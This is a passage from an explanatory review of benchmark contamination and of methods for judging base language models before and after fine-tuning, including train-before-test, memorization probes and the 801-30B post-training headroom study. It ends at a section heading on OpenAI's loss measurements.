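Few developers publish their training data, but the text a model generates gives some clues about it. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) had 92 base models write thousands of texts each from an empty prompt. Models trained on synthetic data, such as Phi and SmolLM, used more question words. Models that wrote many questions also tended to score higher on ARC Challenge and Winogrande, though the models differed in many other ways that could explain the higher scores.

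### Leaks, practice and selection

Test-like data can raise a score in several ways, and each leaves different evidence.

In a leak, the training data contains the test questions, usually because someone copied them to a website or code repository. The model may then repeat an answer it has seen, and the resulting gain in score disappears on new questions.

A model gains from practice when its training data includes other questions in the same form as the test, such as thousands of lettered multiple-choice questions on unrelated subjects. This gain carries over to new questions but may disappear in another format. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when one model became competent at different kinds of question about the same facts. The model could complete sentences after 70,000 training steps and answer multiple-choice questions after 99,000, but it could verify facts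 only in the third stage of pretraining.

Training data can be selected to match a benchmark without containing any of its questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes scoring documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and keeping the top 10% of tokens. Data chosen this way may explain science more clearly, which would help with many other tasks, or it may just resemble the test. Choosing a corpus by the benchmark scores of proxy models also selects for the benchmark, though less directly. Held-out loss has a similar weakness, since a model trained on more code will usually predict code better.

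Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call practice and selection "training on the test task". They regard this, unlike leaks, as acceptable or at least unavoidable, but argue that it makes comparisons between models misleading.

### Older and newer models at equal compute

They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on lettered MMLU and on GSM8K. They divided the models by whether training took place before or after November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention test-like data at about that time. Then they fitted this equation:

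$$A = \alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

$A$ is accuracy, $C$ is pretraining compute, $r$ is the chance level and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Accuracy stays flat until $\log C$ reaches $c_e$, then rises by $\alpha$ for each further unit of $\log C$. $N$ is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so $\theta$ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with equal compute. That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K.

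The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data and tested it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions (30 million tokens) from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions (200 million tokens). They made three passes through the data for each model.

The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose lead almost disappeared. The table shows the gap at equal compute, in percentage points.

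| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, lettered | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, lettered | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU, lettered | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.4 | 0.2 |

On MMLU, the remaining half-point was in favour of the older models. Only the gaps on MMLU-Pro and MATH were still statistically significant.

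If training on test-like data explains the newer models' lead, it should give older models a similar lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the older models on such data and compared them with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. When both groups received further fine-tuning, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each test.

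The newer models' lead also depended on the question format. With cloze scoring, they had no significant advantage on MMLU, ARC Challenge or HellaSwag. Leaked questions would presumably have helped in both formats, so practice at answering with letters is the better explanation.

The fine-tuning may have worked less well on MMLU-Pro because its questions have ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers removed six wrong options from each question, the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. On the hardest MATH problems, newer models kept about four-fifths of their lead. The researchers suggest that their practice problems contained too little mathematical notation, but they did not test this. Alternatively, newer models may be better at difficult mathematics than older models trained with the same compute.

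Fine-tuning might also have held the newer models back. Fine-tuning at the standard learning rate lowered the scores of several of them, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, so the researchers used a rate ten times lower for those. They also tried picking the best of five learning rates for each newer model while leaving the older ones unchanged. Even then, the newer models led by only half a point on MMLU, so the choice of learning rate doesn't explain the result.

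Unequal training on test-like data had a large effect on comparisons between models. Fine-tuning changed a model's MMLU rank by 4.8 places on average, and by as many as 16. Before fine-tuning, every Pythia model scored at chance and Qwen 1.5 looked much better than Llama 2. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same curve. Fine-tuning also shrank the improvement since November 2023 in the best score at each level of compute, to about a sixth of its size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K.

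Newer models still brought progress. Llama 3 8B used about as much pretraining compute as Llama 2 70B and closely matches its scores, but it takes far less compute to run.

The same experiment helps explain the sudden jumps in MMLU scores. Among the older models, scores began to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, and replacing accuracy with the Brier score had not removed the jump. After fine-tuning on 64,000 questions, scores began to rise at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, about 1/23 of the compute. This is good evidence that much of the threshold on lettered MMLU comes from the format. A developer whose small models score at chance could therefore fine-tune them briefly instead of waiting for larger ones.

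### Practice as real learning

Training on test-like data may still make a model better at the task itself. If a developer adds solved arithmetic problems to the pretraining data and the model then solves new ones, it has learned some arithmetic, and users benefit.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think nobody could enforce a ban on using test-like data, so they want evaluators to give every model the same preparation. They compare the situation with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organizers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

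The paper's case is strongest for MMLU, where the cloze results suggest that newer models were better at answering with option letters but didn't know more than older models trained with the same compute. The case is weaker for GSM8K. Fine-tuning on 600,000 worked problems teaches mathematics as well as the format, so equal scores afterwards don't rule out that the newer models were better at mathematics to begin with.

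They do show that a little data was enough to reproduce the lead. Three passes over 200 million tokens come to 0.03% of the 2 trillion tokens in Llama 2's pretraining. A developer measuring pretraining wants to know how good the rest of the corpus is, and an advantage that so little data can reproduce is almost no evidence of that. But someone who plans to use a model as it is should still look at the unadjusted score.

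### Train-before-test

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the correction to 24 benchmarks and 61 base and tuned models with up to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned every model separately for each benchmark, on up to 50,000 examples from that benchmark's training set. They also measured bits per byte on Wikipedia, StackExchange and research papers from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in pretraining.

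The table gives the average Kendall correlation between rankings of the models.

| Rankings compared | Models as released | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Two benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Bits per byte on one collection and one benchmark | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Average bits per byte and average benchmark score | 0.55 | 0.84 |

If there are no ties, the first row means that two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order before fine-tuning and 88% afterwards. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The correlation between the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from only 0.55 to 0.84.

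For base models, bits per byte measured before fine-tuning had an average correlation of 0.78 with benchmark rankings after fine-tuning. For tuned models, the correlation was only 0.51, because instruction tuning tends to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text while raising its benchmark scores. Loss on recent text may therefore be a good measure of a base model's potential that takes little compute, as long as the developer hasn't already instruction-tuned the model.

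This evidence is less relevant to choosing between two training recipes. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and large models trained on a lot of data should do better on almost everything. After fine-tuning, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70% before, and models pretrained with more compute scored higher on that factor. A method could rank these models well and still fail to distinguish between models trained on two different corpora with equal compute. Lourie and colleagues found cases where which corpus looked better depended on the choice of held-out text.

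The method may also look slightly better than it is because Zhang and colleagues left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve after fine-tuning.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. The researchers needed 1,464 fine-tuned models and tried three learning rates for each, which required at least 4,392 training runs. In the earlier study, fine-tuning took about 10,000 hours on H100 chips, compared with 400 for the tests. Zhang and colleagues reply that evaluators would need fewer benchmarks because the rankings agree more closely.

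Many newer benchmarks also have no training set. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) replaces supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning at test time, which doesn't need a training set. This method brought the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA much closer together. Because it risks overfitting to the test, the paper also checks it on held-out questions.

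Preparing every model equally could also change how developers behave. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats leaderboards as a game between developers and proves that, under current benchmarks, the game has no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could gain by changing strategy alone. If evaluators tune every model before testing it, the game has exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, and that equilibrium ranks models by their underlying quality.

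### Completing MATH-500 problems from partial text

Giving every model equal practice can't correct for leaks, because a model that has memorized the answers may keep its advantage. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found strong signs of a leak in the Qwen2.5 base models. They gave each model the first part of a mathematics problem, let it continue with the most probable token at each step, and checked whether it reproduced the rest word for word.

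The table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60% of the text.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In one case, Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the exact MATH-500 question, which is about powers of 2, and then solved it. A model that had not been trained on the problem could hardly have produced the rest. When given 60% of the text of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the problems in MATH-500 but only 2.0% of those in LiveMathBench. Llama correctly answered 2.4% and 1.0%, respectively.

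The newer tests are an important control because models can sometimes guess the end of a problem they haven't seen. Given 80% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of the problems from AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release, and Llama completed 10%.

The leak matters because many researchers have used these models to study reinforcement learning. Some reported that even random rewards raised Qwen2.5's scores on MATH-500, though not Llama's. Wu and colleagues repeated the training with newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards still brought steady gains, but random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve performance.

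Wu and colleagues conclude that leaked data explains the strange results on MATH-500. The completion rates make a leak nearly certain, but how much it raised the scores is less clear. Long arithmetic expressions test a narrower skill than competition problems, so a method could fail on them for reasons unrelated to leaked data. The prompt format also affected the scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much lower with the official chat template than without it, and they found that much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to its score without the template.

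### Pretraining only on instructions and answers

Training on test-like data has made some base models look better than they are. It can also make a model look worse if the evaluator uses methods designed for models trained on raw text.

In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) replaced the whole pretraining corpus with instructions and answers. They turned about 18 million real user queries into templates and matched the templates to web documents. A small model then filled in each template and produced an answer, copying at least 80% of the answer directly from the document. Another model discarded poor instruction-answer pairs.

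They trained models with 1.8 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens of either the original documents or the new pairs. On MixEval, which draws questions from existing benchmarks and uses another model to grade written answers, the model trained on the pairs scored 33.0%, compared with 24.0% for the model trained on the documents. On AlpacaEval, which has requests like those of ordinary users, a judge preferred the answers of the model trained on the pairs 63.6% of the time.

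Patel and colleagues do not report perplexity, and they concede that standard pretraining would probably do better on it. A model trained only on instructions and answers has rarely had to continue a news article or a web page, so its higher loss on such text wouldn't show that it has less knowledge.

Likelihood scoring of short answers has a related problem. An instruction-trained model has learned to write long answers, so it gives little probability to a bare name or phrase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" A standard base model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.30 as the next word. The instruction-trained model might give it only 0.02, because it nearly always begins "The capital of Australia is" and then gives the right city 95% of the time. Answer probability would rank the worse model first. Patel and colleagues therefore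 recommend having the model write its answer and then extracting or grading it.

Their own comparison has the opposite bias. They tested the standard model with an "Instruction:" and "Answer:" template that it had never been trained on, while the new model had been trained on almost nothing else. They say all the models followed the format reasonably well, but they didn't fine-tune both models the same way before the test, which would have been fairer.

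FineInstructions makes the good point that rival methods also train on questions and answers, so the format alone can't explain its lead over them. One rival, which turned documents into question-and-answer pairs, scored 27.1% on MixEval, better than standard pretraining. Yet on AlpacaEval the judge preferred FineInstructions to this rival 76.1% of the time, a larger margin than FineInstructions had over the standard model. Exam-like data seems to have raised the exam score without improving the answers to ordinary requests. The wider range of tasks in FineInstructions probably brought some real improvement, though how much is uncertain.

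### What a developer can check

Release dates are the easiest thing to check first. If a test appeared after the training data was collected, its questions can't have leaked into that data unless they came from older sources. A developer with access to the training data can also search it for overlap. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and items with similar meanings.

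When the training data isn't available, partial-prompt completion is a useful substitute. It should include a recent test and an unrelated model as controls, and it works better when the prompt contains 40% or 60% of each problem than when it contains 80%. A high completion rate is strong evidence of a leak, but a low rate is weaker evidence against one, because a model may have learned from a reworded or translated copy without being able to recite the original.

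Newly written tests avoid leaks. Wu and colleagues' arithmetic generator can produce any number of new problems at any length, although few subjects have problems that are so easy to generate. But new questions don't remove the effect of training on similar ones. Hugging Face chose GPQA and MuSR for the second version of its leaderboard partly because it believed that models had not seen them. Newer models still had a significant lead over older ones on both tests, and that lead disappeared after old and new models were fine-tuned equally.

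A developer can look for practice effects by comparing cloze and lettered scores on the same questions. Equal task training is a more direct test and takes little compute for a developer's own small models. Three passes over the 30 million tokens used for MMLU would add less than 0.1% to the compute of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Developers can fine-tune checkpoints from a single run in the same way to estimate how much post-training could improve them.

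## The 801-30B run, where flat base scores hid gains after fine-tuning

Researchers at the Shanghai Innovation Institute and the company Xinxu AI fine-tuned checkpoints in this way while training 801-30B, a base model with 30 billion parameters, and found some progress that their ordinary benchmarks had not shown. The full-scale run took three months and used 11.8 trillion tokens. They had the resources for only one run of that length, so they had to judge it while it was under way. *No Second Run* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains how they did it.

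The 801-30B team wanted to know how good the model at each checkpoint could become after post-training, which they call post-training headroom. To estimate it, they fine-tuned a copy of the checkpoint on a fixed mix of 6.33 billion tokens and tested the copy. The mix had about 2 billion tokens each of mathematics, science and code, and the rest was examples of following instructions. They did this for 23 checkpoints, making two passes through the data for the 13 earlier ones and one pass for the 10 later ones. The fine-tuning used about 228 billion tokens in total, or 2% of the number used in pretraining.

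### Two stretches of flat base scores

The base score in the table is the average over 22 benchmarks before fine-tuning. The tuned score is the average over 13 benchmarks afterwards.

| Tokens (trillions) | Passes of fine-tuning | Base score | Tuned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 2 | 60.96 | 65.34 |
| 4.6 | 2 | 60.94 | 65.98 |
| 5.3 | 2 | 61.41 | 66.22 |
| 6.0 | 2 | 61.31 | 65.98 |
| 6.5 | 2 | 60.92 | 66.61 |
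| 7.0 | 2 | 60.76 | 66.83 |
| 8.1 | 1 | 64.59 | 70.54 |
| 8.5 | 1 | 64.72 | 71.43 |
| 9.0 | 1 | 65.26 | 71.86 |
| 9.5 | 1 | 65.22 | 72.01 |
| 10.0 | 1 | 64.90 | 72.49 |
| 10.5 | 1 | 64.93 | 72.53 |
| 11.0 | 1 | 64.90 | 72.04 |
| 11.5 | 1 | 65.21 | 72.93 |

Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, the base score stayed near 61 and ended slightly lower than it began, while the tuned score rose by 1.49 points. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion, the base score stayed near 65 and the tuned score rose by 2.39. Cai and colleagues point out that a team looking only at the base score might have unnecessarily stopped the run or changed its recipe.

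Ranking the checkpoints by base score also gave a different order from ranking them by tuned score, especially among the later checkpoints. The rank correlation was 0.796 for the 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.438 for the 10 later ones. Based on the published scores, the two rankings had 78% of the earlier pairs and 67% of the later pairs in the same order.

The second correlation is low partly because the ten checkpoints' base scores all lay within 1.2 points of each other, so small fluctuations could reorder them. Base scores were much better at ranking different models. The team gave the same fine-tuning to six base models whose base scores ranged from 55.7 to 76.7, and all six kept their rank on the 13 benchmarks. The gaps between models changed a lot, though. On MMLU-Pro, with no solved examples in the prompt, 801-30B led Qwen3-30B-A3B by 23 points before fine-tuning and by less than 3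 afterwards.

The number of training tokens predicted the ranking after fine-tuning better than the 22 benchmarks did. Ranking later checkpoints higher gives a rank correlation of 0.96 with the tuned scores in both groups. The run was still improving, so fine-tuning did little to help the team choose a checkpoint, because the latest one was nearly always the best.

### Other reasons for the flat scores

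Cai and colleagues did not repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds, and they warn against reading much into small differences between neighbouring checkpoints. The total gain of 2.39 points is harder to dismiss, because a straight line fitted to the eight fine-tuned scores in the second stretch leaves a typical error of only about 0.4 points.

The change of benchmarks is a bigger problem. Seven of the 22 base benchmarks test common sense or general facts, where a model of this size may have little left to gain. The suite used after fine-tuning focuses more on competition mathematics, programming and following instructions, which the fine-tuning data also covers. Perhaps the model was improving at mathematics and code all along, and a base average that gave those subjects more weight would have risen too. Six benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, appear in both suites,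 so comparing those six before and after fine-tuning would show how much of the difference came from the choice of tests.

The learning rate may also have held the base scores down, since the team did not lower it during the first 11.5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning normally uses a much lower rate, so it may have revealed progress that briefly lowering the rate during pretraining, or merging several checkpoints, would also have shown.

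Elsewhere in the same report, the team suggests that the first plateau may have been linked to a routing imbalance. 801-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through a few of many subnetworks called experts. In one layer, the router began to overload some experts between about 2 and 6 trillion tokens, as the gains in base scores were shrinking. Both explanations could be partly right, since a model can learn more slowly than it should and still learn something that its base score doesn't reflect.

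The base benchmarks still had room for higher scores at 7 trillion tokens. At that point the team halved the share of web text and added more papers, books and question-answer pairs. The base score, which had not risen for nearly 3 trillion tokens, then rose by 3.3 points within half a trillion. The new data may have been better, or the question-answer pairs may have given the model practice at answering test-style questions.

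The same doubt affects the team's comparison of its recipes. Before the main run, the team made two shorter pilot runs. At 1 trillion tokens, the pilots had base scores of 47.78 and 51.96, and the main run had 56.83. The main run included new question-answer data, so some of its lead could come from practice at answering questions. Fine-tuning the three checkpoints in the same way would have tested the recipes better. It would also have been more useful than following a single run, because all three checkpoints had trained on the same number of tokens, so token count couldn't have predicted the differences between them.

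The team checked whether the brief fine-tuning was realistic by applying it to the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B and comparing the result with Qwen's own post-trained version. The briefly tuned model scored higher on 10 of 13 benchmarks. The fine-tuning data therefore seems good, but a test on one model can't show whether brief fine-tuning ranks checkpoints in the same order as full post-training would.

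### Learning aptitude

A model that scores lower after a little fine-tuning may score higher after a lot. To allow for this, Cai and colleagues measure what they call learning aptitude. They fine-tune several base models on the same data for one kind of task, test each model at several points, and fit a line to its scores:

$$s(N) = b + k\,\log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0}$$

$N$ is the amount of tuning data so far, which they count in training steps, and $N_0$ is the amount at the first test. The constant $b$ is the fitted score at that point, and $k$ is the number of points gained each time the data grows tenfold. The amount of data needed to reach a target score $s^*$ is then

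$$N^* = N_0\cdot 10^{(s^*-b)/k}$$

On BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, 801-30B started behind Qwen3-30B-A3B but later overtook it. After 55 steps, 801-30B scored 31.32 and Qwen scored 40.04, but 801-30B's slope was 8.62 points, compared with 3.33 for Qwen.

Using the two first scores as the values of $b$ gives an estimate of where the lines cross. The gap of 8.72 points closes by 5.29 points for every tenfold increase in data, so closing it takes 8.72/5.29, or 1.65, tenfold increases. That is a factor of about 45, which puts the crossing near step 2,450. But 801-30B was ahead at every shared test from step 697 onwards, and it finished at 48.65 against 46.26 after 3,485 steps. It had improved faster at the start than a straight line through its first score allows. The method predicted the right winner but put the crossing far too late.

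The comparison also depends on the target score. By the same numbers, 801-30B needs 25% more data than Qwen to reach 45 points but less than a sixth as much to reach 50. A claim that one base model needs several times less data than another therefore means little without the target score.

On SWE-bench Pro, where models fix problems in real software projects, 801-30B led from the start. It scored 26.95 after 30 steps and 43.37 after 1,922, while Qwen went from 0 to 8.76. Qwen scored zero the first three times it was tested, so a straight line describes its progress poorly. The last stage of 801-30B's pretraining included records of AI agents working on tasks built from real software changes, so its high aptitude on this test may be specific to programming tasks of that kind.

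The team has used learning aptitude only to compare different models. Applying it to the checkpoints of one run would require a series of tests for each checkpoint, and the slopes would probably differ much less between checkpoints than between models.

### The best score over several protocols

The team also looked for headroom without fine-tuning. It tested each checkpoint under several protocols and kept the highest score on each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, the protocols included comparing the likelihoods of the answers, giving five solved examples, and giving only an instruction. HumanEval had five protocols, and the highest-scoring one changed during the run.

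This extends the OLMES rule of keeping the better of two formats. If a model succeeds under any protocol, it has the ability, even if it fails under other protocols.

But the highest score is too high on average, just as it is when evaluators keep the best of several prompt wordings. Suppose a checkpoint's true score is 60% under each of five protocols, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the five scores will average about 62.3%. With two protocols, it would average 61.1%.

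The error matters because it varies between checkpoints. It is largest when several protocols give similar results and almost disappears when one is far ahead, so a checkpoint could seem to improve just because its weaker protocols had caught up with its best one. A team can avoid the problem by choosing the protocol on half of the questions and reporting the score on the other half.

Comparisons between models need the same number of protocols for each model. In its table of base models, the team reported Gemma-4-26B-A4B's best score from several protocols but used fixed settings for the other models, because Gemma was unusually sensitive to the prompt. This favoured Gemma, which still came last.

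### Predicting the result without fine-tuning

Fine-tuning and testing dozens of copies of a large model is too expensive for many teams, and three other studies examine cheaper signals. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has base models choose between two written answers, a method called RuDE. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a base model's sampled answers are correct before reinforcement learning. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) uses tuned models that others have already made from the same starting model.

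| Predictor | What the study compared | What it tried to predict | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average base score | 13 and 10 checkpoints of 801-30B | Score after brief fine-tuning | 0.80 and 0.44 |
| RuDE | 16 base models | Scores of the developers' own tuned versions | Above 0.90 |
| Pass@k of the base model | Checkpoints of small models | Pass@k after reinforcement learning | Generally rising |
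| One existing tuned model | Single problems, for two starting models | Gain on each problem in a new run | 0.52 and 0.34 |

These correlations can't be ranked against each other, because telling a 4-billion-parameter model from a trillion-parameter one is much easier than ordering neighbouring checkpoints, and predicting the result on a single problem is harder than predicting an average.

Li and colleagues built RuDE from questions that come with a detailed list of criteria for a good answer. One strong model writes an answer that meets every criterion and another of about the same length that breaks a chosen number of them. A second strong model checks both. For a question about resuscitation guidelines, the worse answer might recommend the wrong drug but otherwise be good. The base model is given two solved examples and has to choose the better answer, A or B. The full set has 28,683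 pairs, covering medicine, law and finance, complex instructions, and creative writing.

The idea is that a model that already recognizes a good answer needs less training to write one. Accuracy on the pairs had a correlation above 0.90 with the tuned versions' scores, including 0.91 for complex instructions. Scores on MMLU and similar tests only weakly predicted performance on the medical benchmark.

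The result would be more convincing if the 16 models had received the same post-training. Each developer used its own methods, and a company that is good at pretraining is probably good at post-training too. Li and colleagues did run one controlled test, giving three Qwen models the same reinforcement learning on medical questions. The models' final ranking matched their ranking by RuDE score, and Qwen3-4B beat the larger but older Qwen2.5-7B. However, three models are too few to establish much about the method's accuracy.

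The format may also have affected the scores. Guessing between two answers should give 50%, but Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.4% and Gemma3-4B 45.4%, even on the easier pairs. Part of the score may measure whether a base model can handle an A-or-B question at all, and the same problem makes lettered MMLU unreliable for small models. This could hide most of the signal on early checkpoints, where a team would most like to use the method.

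Reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to strengthen, so pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, is a natural predictor of its results. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem 5% of the time, the chance is 56%.

Bansal and colleagues pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of math-rich data and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints along the way. Reinforcement learning helped surprisingly early, raising pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18% after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k after it, on both GSM8K and the harder MATH problems.

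Later checkpoints of one run should do better on both measures anyway, so this alone is modest evidence. Across different pretraining runs, a 4-billion-parameter model began and finished with higher MATH scores than the 1-billion-parameter model, but reinforcement learning didn't improve its scores noticeably more. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining made its gains from reinforcement learning much larger. Base pass@k may therefore predict a model's final score better than its improvement.

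For some early checkpoints, between 4 and 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning failed completely with certain random seeds. The published curves use the runs that worked. A developer who tried only one seed could easily dismiss a promising checkpoint.

Duan asks which problems a model will get better at during post-training. The study covers 18 existing runs, eight from one 1.5-billion-parameter model and ten from another. It looks at competition problems that the starting model solves at most about 10% of the time. One of the starting models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, isn't a base model in the usual sense because it had already been trained on another model's worked solutions.

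Independent runs from the same starting model tended to improve on the same problems. An earlier run's gains on each problem correlated with a new run's gains at 0.52 for the first model and 0.34 for the second. Signals from the starting model itself, such as its success rate or the likelihood it gave to a correct solution, correlated with the new run's gains at 0.36 and 0.17 at best.

These figures are somewhat inflated, because Duan calculated the gains of both runs by subtracting the same measured starting score. If that score happens to be too low on one problem, both runs seem to have improved on it. With separate measurements of the starting score, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.28, still higher than the 0.28 and 0.16 for the best signal from the starting model.

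The method can help a team choose problems for its next round of training, but it doesn't show which of two base models is better. It also transfers poorly between models, since the gains of the two starting models correlated at only 0.25. It relies on tuned versions of a model, which a new base model doesn't have. The study didn't test the obvious substitute, which is to tune an early checkpoint and use its gains to predict those of a later one.

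Duan also found that final accuracy is much easier to predict than improvement. The signals available before training accounted for 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in final accuracy, but only 30% and 24% of the variation in gains. A correlation with final scores, like the one for RuDE, can be high mostly because models that score well before training tend to score well after it.

### High scores after fine-tuning and poor results after reinforcement learning

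Brief fine-tuning leaves out reinforcement learning, and the model that is ahead after the first may not be ahead after the second.

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues used over a million GPU hours to study this question in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025). They fine-tuned models in many ways, gave each the same reinforcement learning, and averaged the results over seven mathematics benchmarks. In one set of experiments with Llama 3 8B, the score after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in the final score.

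Two fine-tuning practices produced especially misleading scores. Repeating the same data for up to eight passes gave better scores than two passes, but worse results after reinforcement learning. Training only on the shortest solutions also raised scores quickly, but led to smaller gains later. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B greatly improved its scores, yet the final results stayed about the same or got worse.

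Pass@64 predicted the final score much better than pass@1 did, with a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.98 compared with 0.69 to 0.78. When only the amount of data and the number of passes over it varied, the loss on held-out solutions did almost as well, at 0.90 and 0.94. A model that has memorized its training examples may score well on average but produce less varied attempts for reinforcement learning to learn from.

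The result doesn't refute the findings from the 801-30B run. Kang and colleagues changed the fine-tuning and kept the starting model fixed, whereas the 801-30B team used the same data and number of passes within each group of checkpoints, so repetition and short examples can't explain why later checkpoints scored higher. But the tuned scores are averages of single attempts, and a gain of 1.5 or 2.4 points could shrink or disappear after reinforcement learning. Reporting pass@64 for the tuned checkpoints would be an easy improvement, since the team already samples up to 32 answers per problem on some tests.

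### Longer pretraining and harder fine-tuning

Fine-tuning also makes models forget. Bansal and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on mathematics lowered their small model's scores on six unrelated benchmarks by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model left them almost unchanged. If models pretrained for longer forget more during fine-tuning, a better base model could end up worse than a weaker one after both are fine-tuned.

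In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3% worse on instruction following and about 2% worse on general benchmarks than the 2.3-trillion-token one. It was roughly level with a checkpoint trained on half as much text. They call this decline catastrophic overtraining.

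To find the cause, they trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on up to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise damaged models more the longer they had trained, and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

A simple calculation shows how this can reverse a ranking. Near a low point of the loss, moving the weights a distance $d$ raises the loss by about

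$$\tfrac{1}{2}hd^2$$

where $h$ measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction. Suppose an early checkpoint has a loss of 2.50 and $h = 10$, while a later one has a loss of 2.40 and $h = 40$. If fine-tuning moves both by 0.1, the early checkpoint rises to 2.55 and the later one to 2.60, so the better base model is now worse. If fine-tuning moves them by only 0.05, they end at 2.51 and 2.45, and the later checkpoint stays ahead.

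The fine-tuning learning rate therefore matters a great deal. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at several learning rates. Among models that learned the new task equally well, those fine-tuned at lower rates kept more of their general ability.

They trace overtraining to the cut in the learning rate late in pretraining, which leaves the model at a point where the loss surface curves more sharply. This could explain part of the OLMo-1B result, because its later checkpoints had also trained at lower learning rates. It is probably not the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small runs, and the longer runs were still more fragile. Rofin and colleagues ran a partial test on another model, SmolLM3, and did not find the effect they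 expected.

Overtraining may also be rare at the sizes developers care about. Springer and colleagues did not find it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but OLMo-1B began to decline after about 2,500 tokens per parameter. By the end of its second plateau, 801-30B had seen about 380 tokens per parameter, or 3,800 counting only the 3 billion parameters active for each token, and its tuned scores were still rising.

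But those scores could have missed some forgetting, because the 13 benchmarks mostly cover the subjects in the fine-tuning data. The team also kept the learning rate constant through both plateaus and lowered it only in the last 200 billion tokens. If the learning-rate explanation is right, the model would have become more fragile only then. A team that tracks its progress with brief fine-tuning should repeat the test after the final cut in the learning rate, try more than one fine-tuning learning rate, and include some benchmarks unrelated to the tuning data.

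## OpenAI's record of pretraining loss as a measure of progress

Loss on held-out text takes far less compute to measure than post-training headroom does, and unlike many benchmark scores, it can still improve in the strongest models. But until recently, the companies that trained those models published almost no loss figures for them.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the company's loss measurements going back to GPT-3.5 and argues that developers should use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

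### Thirteen models tested on OpenAI's own code

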